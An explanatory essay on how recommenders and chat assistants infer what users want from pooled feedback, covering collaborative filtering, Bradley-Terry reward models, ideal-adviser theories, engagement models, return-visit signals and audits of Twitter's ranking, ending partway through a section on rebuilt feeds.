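# Inferring what users want from pooled feedback, and the risk of preference lock-in

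## What systems learn from feedback and what people want on reflection

Social media feeds, video and music apps, online shops and AI chat assistants adjust what they show people to what those people seem to want. They infer this from feedback such as clicks, watch time, star ratings, thumbs up or down, and choices between two answers. A recommender is a system that selects and orders items for a user by predicting how that user will respond. Companies usually train one on pooled feedback, meaning feedback from many users together. They may then personalise it, using data about each user to fit its output to that user. One worry is that people's feedback may be a poor guide to what they would want if they thought about it. Another is that a system that acts on its estimate of what a person wants also influences that person, which can make the estimate come true, or at least keep it from changing.

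### Three kinds of preference

Daniel, an imaginary user, opens a video app most evenings after work. He watches clips of street fights to the end and skips nearly everything else. When the app asks him to pick topics, he ticks world news because he feels he ought to follow it. But he sleeps badly after an hour of fights, the news leaves him anxious and no better able to do anything about it, and his doctor has told him to change how he eats. If he thought all this through, he would instead choose to watch twenty minutes of cooking videos and then go to bed.

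The fights are Daniel's revealed preference, what an observer infers he wants from what he did. World news is his stated preference, what he says he wants when asked. Cooking and an early night are his reflective preference, what he would want after considering his goals, values and the relevant facts.

Choices, stated preferences and reflective preferences are all flawed guides to what people want. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) compares how economists, psychologists and engineers use the word "preference". Choices reveal what people want only to the extent that people choose rationally, and people have limited time and knowledge. Behaviour alone cannot establish both what someone wants and how rationally they pursue it. People may not answer direct questions honestly, and the wording can sway their answers. Nobody can observe what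 a person would want on reflection.

### From many people's feedback to one person's prediction

Collaborative filtering is the classic way to predict one user's preferences from many users' feedback. It assumes, as Franklin and colleagues describe it, that a user's preferences resemble those of other users with similar behaviour or background. Here is a toy version with four users and four topics, scored from 1 to 5. An app might collect these scores as star ratings or infer them from how much of each clip a person watched.

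| | Street fights | Cooking | World news | Crash compilations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 5 | 2 | 2 | ? |
| Ana | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Carla | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The app has no score for Daniel on crash compilations, so it estimates one by comparing him with the others on the three remaining topics. Some people, like Ana, score everything low, so the app first subtracts each person's average over those three topics from their scores. Daniel's average is 3, and his scores become +2, −1, −1. Ana's average is 2, and her scores also become +2, −1, −1, so her correlation with Daniel is 1. Ben's scores become +2, 0, −2, which gives a correlation of 0.87. Carla's become −2, +1, +1, the exact opposite of Daniel's, so her correlation is −1.

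Now the app looks at what Ana and Ben, the two people who resemble Daniel, made of crash compilations. Ana scored them 1 above her average and Ben 2 above his. Weighting each by similarity gives

(1 × 1 + 0.87 × 2) / (1 + 0.87) ≈ 1.46

Adding that to Daniel's average of 3 gives a predicted score of about 4.5, so crash compilations go to the top of his feed. Commercial recommenders serve millions of users and use much richer models, but they still base their predictions for one person on data from others who behaved similarly.

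But the calculation leaves out Carla, who watches cooking videos and skips fights, which is roughly how Daniel would like to spend his evenings. Versions that keep negative correlations treat her dislike of crash compilations as evidence that he will like them, which raises his predicted score for them to about 4.65.

The arithmetic is correct, and 4.5 may well be a good forecast of what Daniel will watch. Franklin and colleagues report that the industry has largely abandoned recommenders that draw on users' ratings, because they predict behaviour less well. That counts against ratings only if behaviour is what recommenders should predict.

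Chat assistants need a different calculation, since the feedback often comes as a choice between two responses to the same prompt. Developers use such choices to train a reward model, which gives any new response a score, and they then train the assistant towards responses that score high. The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has score s(A) and response B has score s(B), the probability that a person picks A is

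P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person picks A is one half. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 0.73. Conversely, if 80% of people pick A, its score must be higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is −ln P(winner over loser). The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the winner 1 point ahead and 1.31 if it scored the winner 1 point behind, so mistakes affect the adjustment more than correct rankings do.

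The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A high score therefore shows that people pick a response over the alternatives, but it doesn't show whether any of the responses was good. The 80% figure is also ambiguous. It could come from raters who all lean mildly towards A, or from a group in which four-fifths strongly want A and one-fifth strongly want B. The gap is 1.39 in both cases. When raters want different things, the fitted scores amount to a tally of votes, close to what voting theorists call a Borda count.

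### What clicks miss and what ratings miss

Daniel's watching is implicit feedback, because he watched for its own sake and the app inferred what he wanted. The topics he ticked are explicit feedback, which he gave to tell the app what he wanted.

Implicit feedback is plentiful and takes no effort from the user. Its weakness is timing, according to Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), because people usually browse and even buy before they have experienced the item. One- and two-star reviews from confirmed buyers show that people can dislike what they bought. A missing click is also hard to interpret. Daniel has never clicked on a guitar lesson, but he may dislike them or the app may never have shown him one. Researchers also tend to treat implicit feedback as positive only, which leaves no way to record that someone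 regretted watching something.

Someone who rates a film after watching it knows what the film was like. But Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, citing earlier work, that rating takes effort, few people do it, and those who do are more expressive than those who don't. Adomavicius and colleagues describe a subtler problem they call preference pollution, in which the predicted score a user sees before watching influences the rating they give afterwards. The system then treats that rating as independent evidence about the user, even though it partly reflects the system's own prediction.

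The distinction between the two kinds of feedback has also become less clear. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found people deliberately clicking and skipping to steer their feeds, which they call intentional implicit feedback. They illustrate it with Ariela, a design student whose feeds have become repetitive. On Douyin she skips quickly past videos she normally enjoys, such as cat videos, hoping for something different. Her log will record the skips, but not whether she has lost interest in cat videos for good or has just seen enough of them this week.

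### What "on reflection" could mean

No form of feedback directly shows that Daniel would want cooking videos on reflection. To judge how close a system comes to inferring that preference, we need to know what "would want on reflection" means, and most of the work on that question comes from moral philosophy.

People can want something that is bad for them because they lack information. In an example from Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986), a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk, unaware that he is dehydrated. Water would make him feel better and milk would make him feel worse. *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016), a blog commentary on the essay, stresses that this is true whatever Lonnie believes or wants.

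An obvious repair, asking what Lonnie would want if he knew all the facts, nearly works but fails in some cases. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay by crazy88 and a co-author on the forum LessWrong, describes a woman who wants to see a film and would do well to look up the showtimes. A fully informed version of her already knows them, so she has no wish to look them up. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes a labourer without schooling whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self would like a hard mathematical problem, but that is little evidence of what is good for the labourer.

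Railton's answer is to make the informed self an adviser. In the definition that Shemmer quotes, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he looked at his present situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of reasoning. The adviser chooses on behalf of his less informed self, who still needs information the adviser already has, such as the showtimes.

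Eliezer Yudkowsky came to a similar idea from a different problem, the question of what goal one could safely give a superintelligent machine. In Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing over box A follows his instruction and doesn't help him. Fred's decision is A, and his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's term, is B. In harder cases a helper has to extrapolate, working out what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wishes he were. (The full proposal extends this to all of humanity and acts where the extrapolated wishes cohere.)

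Yudkowsky grades an extrapolation of what a hypothetical person, Fred, would want by its distance. The distance is short if Fred would readily agree once someone explained the extrapolation, medium if he would first need long education and argument, and long if it would baffle him as he is now. Yudkowsky uses two more measures to judge how far to trust the result. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred might equally well end up wanting any of several different things. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred won't want a banana if he gets it but will complain if he doesn't.

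Someone still has to choose the conditions of reflection. Franklin and colleagues argue that even conditions that sound neutral, such as calm, full information and plenty of time, are preferences about preferences, or meta-preferences. Some people feel that their real wishes come out in heated moments. A designer who counts only what Daniel wants when he is calm is settling, quite possibly correctly, a question that Daniel himself may be torn about.

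### Objections from the order of experiences

David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt that anyone could occupy the adviser's position. Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that a person can judge some lives only by living them, but that living one of them changes the person judging. His example, which he repeats in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), is the first kiss. An adviser comparing all your possible first kisses has to know what each would be like, but after the first of them, no other can be a first kiss. The adviser's verdict may therefore depend on the order of the experiences, and no order is better justified than the others.

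One could give the adviser amnesia after each life and restore all the memories at the end. In crazy88's summary, Sobel replies that remembering a life from a very different frame of mind may be unlike having lived it, and that the procedure might drive the adviser mad. Another problem is that a person's outlook changes over the years, so there is a different ideal adviser for each stage, and these advisers may disagree.

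Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questions whether a fully informed adviser could compare the lives open to a person. Someone deciding between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business, is deciding which person to become, and each of those people would value different things. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, illustrates the difficulty with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Only a certain sort of person can appreciate either life from the inside. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that they had no settled character from which to prefer one. Rosati also asks why anybody should care what this adviser recommends. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them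 who loves chocolate would like it.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows that the ideal adviser is perplexing, but not that it is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to accounts that require *full* information, not to those that ask what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. In 2009, Sobel himself still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible available. On his view, informing a desire makes it a desire for the thing as it really is, not as the person wrongly imagines it. That seems right, and it doesn't require an adviser who has lived every life.

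### What a designer can still use

crazy88 and the co-author distinguish theories of what is good for someone from methods for finding it out. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are much stronger against the theories. A philosopher who defines a person's good needs an answer for every possible life, whereas the designer of a feed only needs a better guess than clicks alone would provide.

Daniel's choice this evening is small enough that he can try both options and compare them. Twenty minutes of cooking videos won't make him forget the appeal of street-fight videos. Sobel illustrates good procedure with an ice-cream tasting in which the testers cleanse the palate between flavours and vary the order. A designer can do much the same by asking people both before and after they watch, on different days, and with the options in a different order. If the answers keep changing with the order, the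 designer has reason to distrust all of them. Sobel also defends the parent's "try it, you might like it" and the habit of asking locals which restaurants are good. A recommender's designer can similarly consult people who resemble the user and have tried both options. The table above draws on people who had watched the same clips, but nobody asked them whether they were glad they had.

Yudkowsky argues that in everyday life, a helper should not extrapolate what someone wants past the point where that person would readily agree. If the person has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. An app could tell Daniel that he tends to sleep badly after fight clips and offer him a shorter session. If he hears this and says no, the designer should not overrule him on the grounds that a better-informed Daniel would agree. Yudkowsky would also give distant extrapolations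 more weight as warnings than as instructions. The designer of a feed would then be quicker to hold back content that people predictably regret than to promote content they are expected to come to love.

The *too many voices* problem also has a partial remedy. The LessWrong essay borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament, in which versions of a person from different times and lines of development vote and trade. A company can't convene such a parliament, but it can ask Daniel on Sunday morning as well as on Thursday at midnight, without treating either answer as what he really wants.

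None of this handles slow change well. Each evening is a small choice, but a thousand evenings of watching fights and crashes might leave a man with different tastes and different friends, and then the question is again which person to become. Asking him afterwards whether he is content would not settle it, because the feed helped shape the tastes he would judge by. A comment under the LessWrong essay gives the extreme case of a heroin addict who is sure that heroin is an excellent idea. The fact that people would think so once addicted is no reason to give them heroin now. The commenter would judge possible futures by the values the person currently holds. That rule protects Daniel from a feed that changes his tastes until he approves of it. But it would also have kept many people from things they later came to love, and were right to love, so it can hardly be the whole answer.

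### Lock-in, over-personalisation and plain stable taste

A preference shift is a change in a user's preferences caused by what a system shows them. Preference lock-in is a state in which a system's picture of a user, or of all users, keeps reproducing itself, so that other preferences become hard to form, express or return to.

Daniel's table shows how it could begin. The app puts crash compilations at the top, he watches them through, and his row gains a 5. When the app compares users again over all four topics, Daniel's similarity to Ben, the keenest watcher of crashes, rises from 0.87 to 0.90, so the next prediction gives Ben's scores slightly more weight. The app still doesn't show Daniel guitar lessons, so it never gets a score for them. Adomavicius and colleagues point out that a recommender gathers most of its data on items it picked itself, which are far from a fair sample of what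 the user might have enjoyed.

Over-personalisation is a different fault from lock-in. A system over-personalises when it uses information about a user in ways that are irrelevant, repetitive, flattering or intrusive, and so serves the user worse. For example, Daniel might ask a chat assistant for a birthday cake recipe for his niece and get a paragraph about his own diet. This can happen in a single reply, without a feedback loop. Lock-in can occur without personalisation, if a single model gives everybody the same answers and its developers then train the next model on what people wrote after reading them.

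A narrow feed doesn't prove lock-in. A woman who has played Bach every morning for thirty years may have a music feed at least as narrow as Daniel's video feed, and the system may be right about her taste. Telling the two cases apart requires asking what would happen if her interests changed. If she became curious about jazz, would she come across any, would her first hesitant clicks on it count, and could she get back to Bach afterwards? If the answer to all three is yes, her taste is stable and the feed is following it.

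Another test is to switch the system off and see whether the taste lasts. This requires some record of what the person liked before, because a taste that a feed instilled years ago might last, just as her love of Bach would. Ariela falls somewhere in between. She has noticed the repetition and is resisting it by searching, pressing "Not interested" and skipping quickly past videos she likes. If the feed changes in response, she was never locked in, but if it treats the skips as a passing mood and continues as before, she is at least partly locked in, and her watch history will look much like that of someone who just loves cats.

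## A model of a platform that sees only engagement

A company that cared only about Daniel's good could still give him a bad feed if it judged the feed by how long he watched. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of how this happens. The model deliberately leaves out advertising revenue. The platform wants its users to be happy, but it observes only what they do and takes longer sessions as a sign that they are happier.

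They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of potato chips, concludes that the guest loves chips, and refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed the refill, but the host can't tell these cases apart by looking at an empty bowl.

### Two selves in one session

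In the model, a user watches a stream of items, and two decision-makers inside the user share control. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item, while System 2 is deliberate and thinks ahead. If an item appeals to System 1, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, System 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, knowing how often System 1 will take over.

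Four numbers describe the user's situation:

- p is the *moreishness* of the content, the probability that an item appeals to System 1.
- q is its *span*, the probability after each item that System 2 still wants more. Otherwise System 2 is done, and later items in the session are worth nothing to it.
- v is the average *value* to System 2 of an item watched before it is done.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time an item takes.

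A session then has two parts. While System 2 still wants to be there, the session has a probability of 1 − q of reaching its natural end after each item, so this part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item brings a net gain of v − W. After that, the user stays only as long as System 1 keeps reaching for the next item. This overrun lasts p + p² + p³ + …, or p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W. Adding up the two parts gives the average session length T and the average utility S:

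T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, System 2 keeps the user away, and both S and T are zero. The company can measure T but not S. A higher p raises T and lowers S.

### Longer sessions, for better and for worse

Suppose Daniel has W = 1, v = 2, q = 0.8 and p = 0. He watches five items on average, each worth 1 more to him than his alternatives, so a visit is worth 5.

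The company tests two changes. The first adds better cooking videos, which raises q to 0.875 and v to 2.075. Sessions grow to 1/0.125 = 8 items, and a visit is worth 1.075 × 8 = 8.6. The second ends every clip on a cliffhanger, which raises p to 0.75 and leaves q and v unchanged. Sessions again grow to 5 + 3 = 8 items, but Daniel spends the last three wishing he had stopped, and the visit is worth 5 − 3 = 2. An experiment that records only session length would give the same result for both changes.

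If the company likes the result and adds more cliffhangers, this happens:

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement climbs faster and faster until Daniel quits. At p = 0.85 a visit would leave him 0.67 worse off on average, so he no longer opens the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only moreishness, engagement always peaks where utility has fallen to zero. They connect this to people who go "cold turkey" and announce that they are deleting their accounts, often after using them more than anyone else.

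The break is abrupt because Daniel's decision to open the app depends only on whether a visit is worth more to him than staying away, so the value of a visit can fall from 5 to 1 without changing his decision. On a real platform, users have different alternatives and would not all leave at once. With the numbers above, someone whose alternatives are worth 1.5 per item leaves before p reaches 0.75, while Daniel is still there and watching more than ever. A company that tracked only average session length among the people who visit would see improvement, but if it also counted visitors, it would see that some had left.

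Moreishness isn't always bad, since content that grabs System 1 may also please System 2. Suppose v rises with p, as v = 2 + 0.8p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens sessions from 5 items to 6 and raises utility from 5 to 6. At p = 0.75, sessions are 8 items long and utility is back at 5, and by about p = 0.9 utility has fallen to zero. A company that maximised engagement would therefore raise p beyond the level that maximises utility.

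### The content manifold

A company controls p, q and v only indirectly, by choosing features such as topic, length and style. Each choice gives a combination of the three numbers, and Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of all combinations the company can reach its *content manifold*. Cliffhangers moved Daniel's app along one line through this set, and better cooking videos moved it along another. Mixing genres gives the weighted average of their numbers, so a feed that is half fights and half cooking lies midway between the two.

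Whether engagement is a good guide depends on the shape of the manifold. If the feed that maximises engagement is strictly worse for the user than the best available feed, it must either be more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value. The second case can occur without any impulse. Suppose a short, clear cooking lesson has v = 3 and q = 0.5, and a padded series on the same dish has v = 1.2 and q = 0.9, both with p = 0. The lesson takes 2 items and is worth 4, while the series takes 10 items and is worth 2. A platform that maximises engagement would choose the series.

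Engagement is a safe target if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. If p never exceeds 0.1, every value lies within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed for the user gives sessions of 5 items, then the user loses at most about 0.73 out of a utility of around 5 when the company maximises engagement. But this is a strong condition, and in the model the company can't observe whether it holds.

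The model also leaves open which way real platforms tend to move. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that they drift towards System 1 because fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less between people. This makes them easier to predict, so a system trained to predict behaviour learns them best. The argument is plausible, but her article is a position paper without new data, and audits of real feeds are a better test.

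A company can try to find out whether users are staying on impulse by changing a feature whose effect on impulse it thinks it understands. Autoplay removes a moment when System 2 might have ended the session. If switching it on lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos, gossip is probably the more moreish. A suggested break adds such a moment, and users who leave as soon as it appears were probably staying on impulse. The effect of offering more choice is harder to interpret, because it gives System 2 better options but also gives System 1 more to react to. If each of five thumbnails independently has a 20% chance of catching System 1, at least one will do so 67% of the time.

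Kleinberg and colleagues suggest these tests, along with user surveys. They point out that the conclusions depend on the designer's beliefs about how autoplay or a break affects people, and that the data alone couldn't supply those beliefs.

### Why behaviour cannot settle what someone wants

The model also depends on a decision about whose preferences count. Kleinberg and his co-authors treat System 2's preferences as the user's own and System 1's as an obstacle to them. Daniel's watch history is equally consistent with the view that he loves street fights, and that cooking and early nights are his doctor's idea.

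Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more data would not resolve the disagreement. They describe a person using a reward function and a planner. The *reward function* scores how much the person wants each action in each situation. The *planner* turns those scores into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and weaknesses. They then assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so the observer has nothing left to learn by watching.

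Even so, any reward function at all fits the behaviour. The proof takes one line. For any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function happens to be, and you can pair that planner with any reward function you like. Here are four readings of Daniel that predict exactly the same viewing:

| What Daniel wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Whatever he in fact does | He always takes the action he wants most |
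| Cooking videos and an early night | He gives in to impulse |
| Anything except what he in fact does | He always takes the action he wants least |
| Nothing at all | He follows a fixed routine |

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. Any such program must contain Daniel's behaviour in some form, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces it. So the program for a reading can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The three silly readings in the table add only a few lines to that program, which puts them among the simplest possible.

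Favouring the simplest explanation of Daniel's behaviour isn't even enough to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If we reverse the reward function in any explanation and have the planner reverse it back before acting, the predicted behaviour stays the same and the program grows by little more than two minus signs.

The sensible reading is probably longer than the silly ones, though here the two authors argue this without proving it. It has to record how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, seemingly more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human irrationality would contain a vast number of such details. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so even complete knowledge of behaviour wouldn't be enough to fill in these details.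 The results depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible reading is a single character, but the authors argue that no reasonable language would be like that.

Nobody thinks Daniel hates street fights and always does the opposite of what he wants, but his behaviour fits that reading perfectly, so we have to rule it out by assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They note that people must share many of these assumptions, because we judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. They hope that a few modest assumptions would let a system learn the rest from data.

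Assumptions that are both true and strong enough to be useful are hard to find. A common one is that people choose what they want, apart from random slips. It fails when the slips are systematic, because every late night of street fights then counts as more evidence that Daniel prefers them to sleep. Some researchers instead assume a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to the present, and estimate its strength together with the person's preferences. Asking people also helps, but their answers are behaviour too, and we can infer preferences from them only if we assume that people know what they want and report it honestly.

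Both that assumption and the one about System 2 are often reasonable. If a person decides at noon to be in bed by eleven, and regrets at one in the morning that he isn't, we have good grounds to side with the noon decision. But we supply those grounds when we interpret his behaviour, and a platform that relies on them should be able to state them.

### Return visits as a signal

Another possible assumption concerns when users return. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024) assume that a session that only gratified an impulse may bring someone back within hours but has no lasting effect, while a useful session keeps bringing them back over a longer period. They therefore propose to infer what content is worth to users from the timing of their visits. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, users either turn up or quit. Agarwal and colleagues find this too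 crude and let the rate of visits rise and fall.

They use a *Hawkes process*, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use the same mathematics for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Here the events are visits, and a user's visiting rate at any moment is

μ + the sum over past visits of [α₁β₁ exp(−β₁s) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂s)]

where s is the time since the past visit in question. The base rate μ covers visits that no earlier session prompted. The number α₁ is how many further visits a session directly triggers, on average, through System 1, and β₁ is how quickly that effect fades. The numbers α₂ and β₂ do the same for System 2. The researchers assume that β₁ is larger than β₂, so impulse fades faster.

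Both α's depend on what the user watched. The platform already describes each item by a list of features. Each user has two further lists, one for what they find moreish and one for what they find useful. The better a session matches the moreish list, the higher its α₁, and likewise for the useful list and α₂. The method estimates the user's two lists by finding the values that make the observed visit times most probable. The platform can then rank items by the useful list alone.

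For an example, take the decay rates from the researchers' simulations, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, and let the unit of time be a day. Suppose an evening of street fights has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1 for Daniel, and an evening of cooking videos has them the other way round. Each evening then adds this much to his visiting rate, in visits per day:

| Time since the session | After street fights | After cooking videos |
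|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Street fights draw the user back more strongly for about the first eleven hours, and cooking does after that. Over the long run, each evening directly triggers half a visit on average, so a company that only counted the resulting visits could not tell the two evenings apart. It could distinguish them if it also looked at when the visits occurred.

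Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the visit times determine every parameter in the model. The proof assumes that the two decay rates differ, that the sessions cover a wide enough range of content, and that the items on offer at a given moment don't depend on when the user visited before. A feed that relearns the user's tastes after every visit would violate the last assumption, and many feeds do something similar.

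The mathematics separates a fast effect from a slow one, but the data don't show that the slow effect is utility. That label comes from the researchers' assumption that impulse fades faster, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The assumption is at least clear and open to challenge.

### How well it works, and what would fool it

The researchers tested the method on simulated visits generated from their own model, so the tests show that it can recover the truth when their assumptions hold. When they used the estimated useful list to choose ten items from a thousand, the items scored as high on utility as the set-up allowed. Choosing by engagement, which they took to be the sum of the two lists, gave only about half as much utility once the lists conflicted even slightly. The errors in both lists were very large when System 1 and System 2 faded at the same rate,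 and shrank as the rates moved apart.

That last experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling the visits of people who behave alike into one "super user". This would supply enough data, but the platform would again be inferring what Daniel finds useful from people who resemble him.

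Habit need not bias the method's estimates. If Daniel opens the app on the bus every morning whatever it showed him the day before, those visits belong in the base rate and aren't attributed to any video. (The researchers mention that the base rate could vary with the time of day, which would fit him better.) Addiction is a much more serious problem. If a gambling stream leaves him with a craving that lasts for days, its effect on his visits fades slowly, and the method counts the craving as utility. The researchers do not model long-term addiction, and they concede that people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their goals. They still expect return visits, averaged over many people, to be a better guide than engagement, and they cite earlier evidence that utility and retention are correlated.

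The method can also miss real benefits. Daniel might learn five good recipes and then spend a month cooking them without opening the app, and the videos that taught him would look worthless. He might also stay away because he has had enough videos for a while. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) presents an earlier model in which good recommendations raise the rate of visits but long consumption reduces the user's interest, so visits could drop because the user has consumed too much good content.

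A platform can treat return visits as evidence of what helped someone, or as a goal in themselves. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could raise its number of daily users by making every session leave people wanting more, so that they keep coming straight back. Recent work in industry nevertheless treats return as the goal. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a system at Pinterest, an app for collecting images, that predicts both whether users will save an item and whether they will come back to it. Pinterest has deployed the system in the recommendations shown alongside an image. The stated reason for pursuing retention is that it drives growth and revenue.

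*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) comes closer to testing the idea that some engagement lasts and some doesn't. It examines people who had been active on at most one day in each of two successive weeks, and what they did on the day before any change in their activity. About 4% of them returned, meaning they were active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. For several shallow kinds of engagement, the association with returning reversed direction once the analysis adjusted for how much content people had seen. Saving items and engaging deeply with varied content predicted a return with or without that adjustment.

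This correlation fits the view that deeper engagement has longer effects, but people who save things may have been more likely to return anyway. The study also notes that data on return visits are sparse and arrive late, and that any single recommendation is only partly responsible for a return. Because the study measures success by activity, a user who went from one day a week to three because he had found a hobby would count the same as one who made the same change and had started losing sleep.

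## Two audits of what X shows and what its users say they want

The platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model never learns whether its users are happy with what they watched. Outside researchers can ask them, and two groups have done so for X, called Twitter until July 2023. Both collected what the site showed real users and compared it with what those users said they wanted or valued.

### Ten ranked tweets and ten recent ones

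*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 audit of Twitter's ranking with 806 American users. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user, covering the page so the user couldn't see them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed, as a chronological feed would have shown. Twitter's ranking relied on predicted engagement, such as how likely a user was to reply to a tweet, retweet it or linger on it for two minutes.

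The users then rated the tweets from both sets, shuffled together. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was, and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also gave its leaning and noted whether it attacked the other side. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them others like it, answering yes, no or indifferent.

Because each user rated both sets, differences between people largely cancel out. Someone who follows furious columnists will find furious tweets in both sets, so any difference between her two sets of ratings comes mainly from the ranking. The last question is needed because she may follow the columnists precisely for their most furious tweets, in which case a ranking that picked those out would show her what she wants.

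The researchers express the differences in standard deviations. A longer preprint with the same title, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), gives the raw figures. On a scale from 0 (not at all angry) to 4 (extremely angry), the ranked tweets scored 0.19 higher on average than the chronological ones. Users' average scores for their chronological tweets had a standard deviation of about 0.40, so the difference is 0.19/0.40, or roughly 0.47 standard deviations.

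By the same measure, the ranked tweets were more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the author's political out-group (0.24). They expressed more sadness (0.22) and anxiety (0.23), but no more happiness. Among political tweets alone, the effect on anger was 0.75. Readers felt worse about the other side afterwards (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). They also felt angrier (0.27) and a little happier (0.12). The researchers had predicted that the ranking would make people less angry, because contented users would be more likely to come back.

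Readers can misjudge an author's mood, so the team also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets. The results were similar, except that GPT-4 rated the ranked political tweets as even angrier than the readers did.

The answers about what users wanted were much less dramatic:

| | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: yes | 63% | 65% |
| All tweets: no | 13% | 13% |
| Political tweets: yes | 60% | 56% |
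| Political tweets: no | 16% | 22% |

Users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06 standard deviations) but wanted the ranked political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. Revealed preference therefore clearly favours the ranking, while stated preference barely favours it overall and goes against it for politics. Even for political tweets, users said they wanted more than half of what the ranking picked.

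Some of the gap may not come from what Twitter learned from its users. Elon Musk, the company's owner, appeared 1,387 times in the ranked sets and 151 times in the chronological ones, and no other account gained nearly as much. The newsletter Platformer had just alleged that Twitter was artificially boosting his tweets, which he denied.

### A feed rebuilt from users' answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build the feed each user seemed to want. They took the roughly twenty tweets a user had rated, scored each as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept the ten with the highest scores. They first broke ties at random, then built a variant that broke ties in favour of tweets that didn't attack a political out-group. The table compares both feeds with Twitter's own, with all effects in standard deviations relative to the chronological feed.

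| | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference, random ties | Stated preference, ties against hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger in tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the out-group | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Reader wants such tweets | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

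Only the last row is true by construction. With ties broken at random, the rebuilt feed has about a quarter of the extra anger in Twitter's ranking and less than a fifth of the extra partisanship and hostility. It is still a little angrier than the chronological feed, perhaps because Twitter's ranking had selected half of the tweets from which the rebuilt feed was drawn.

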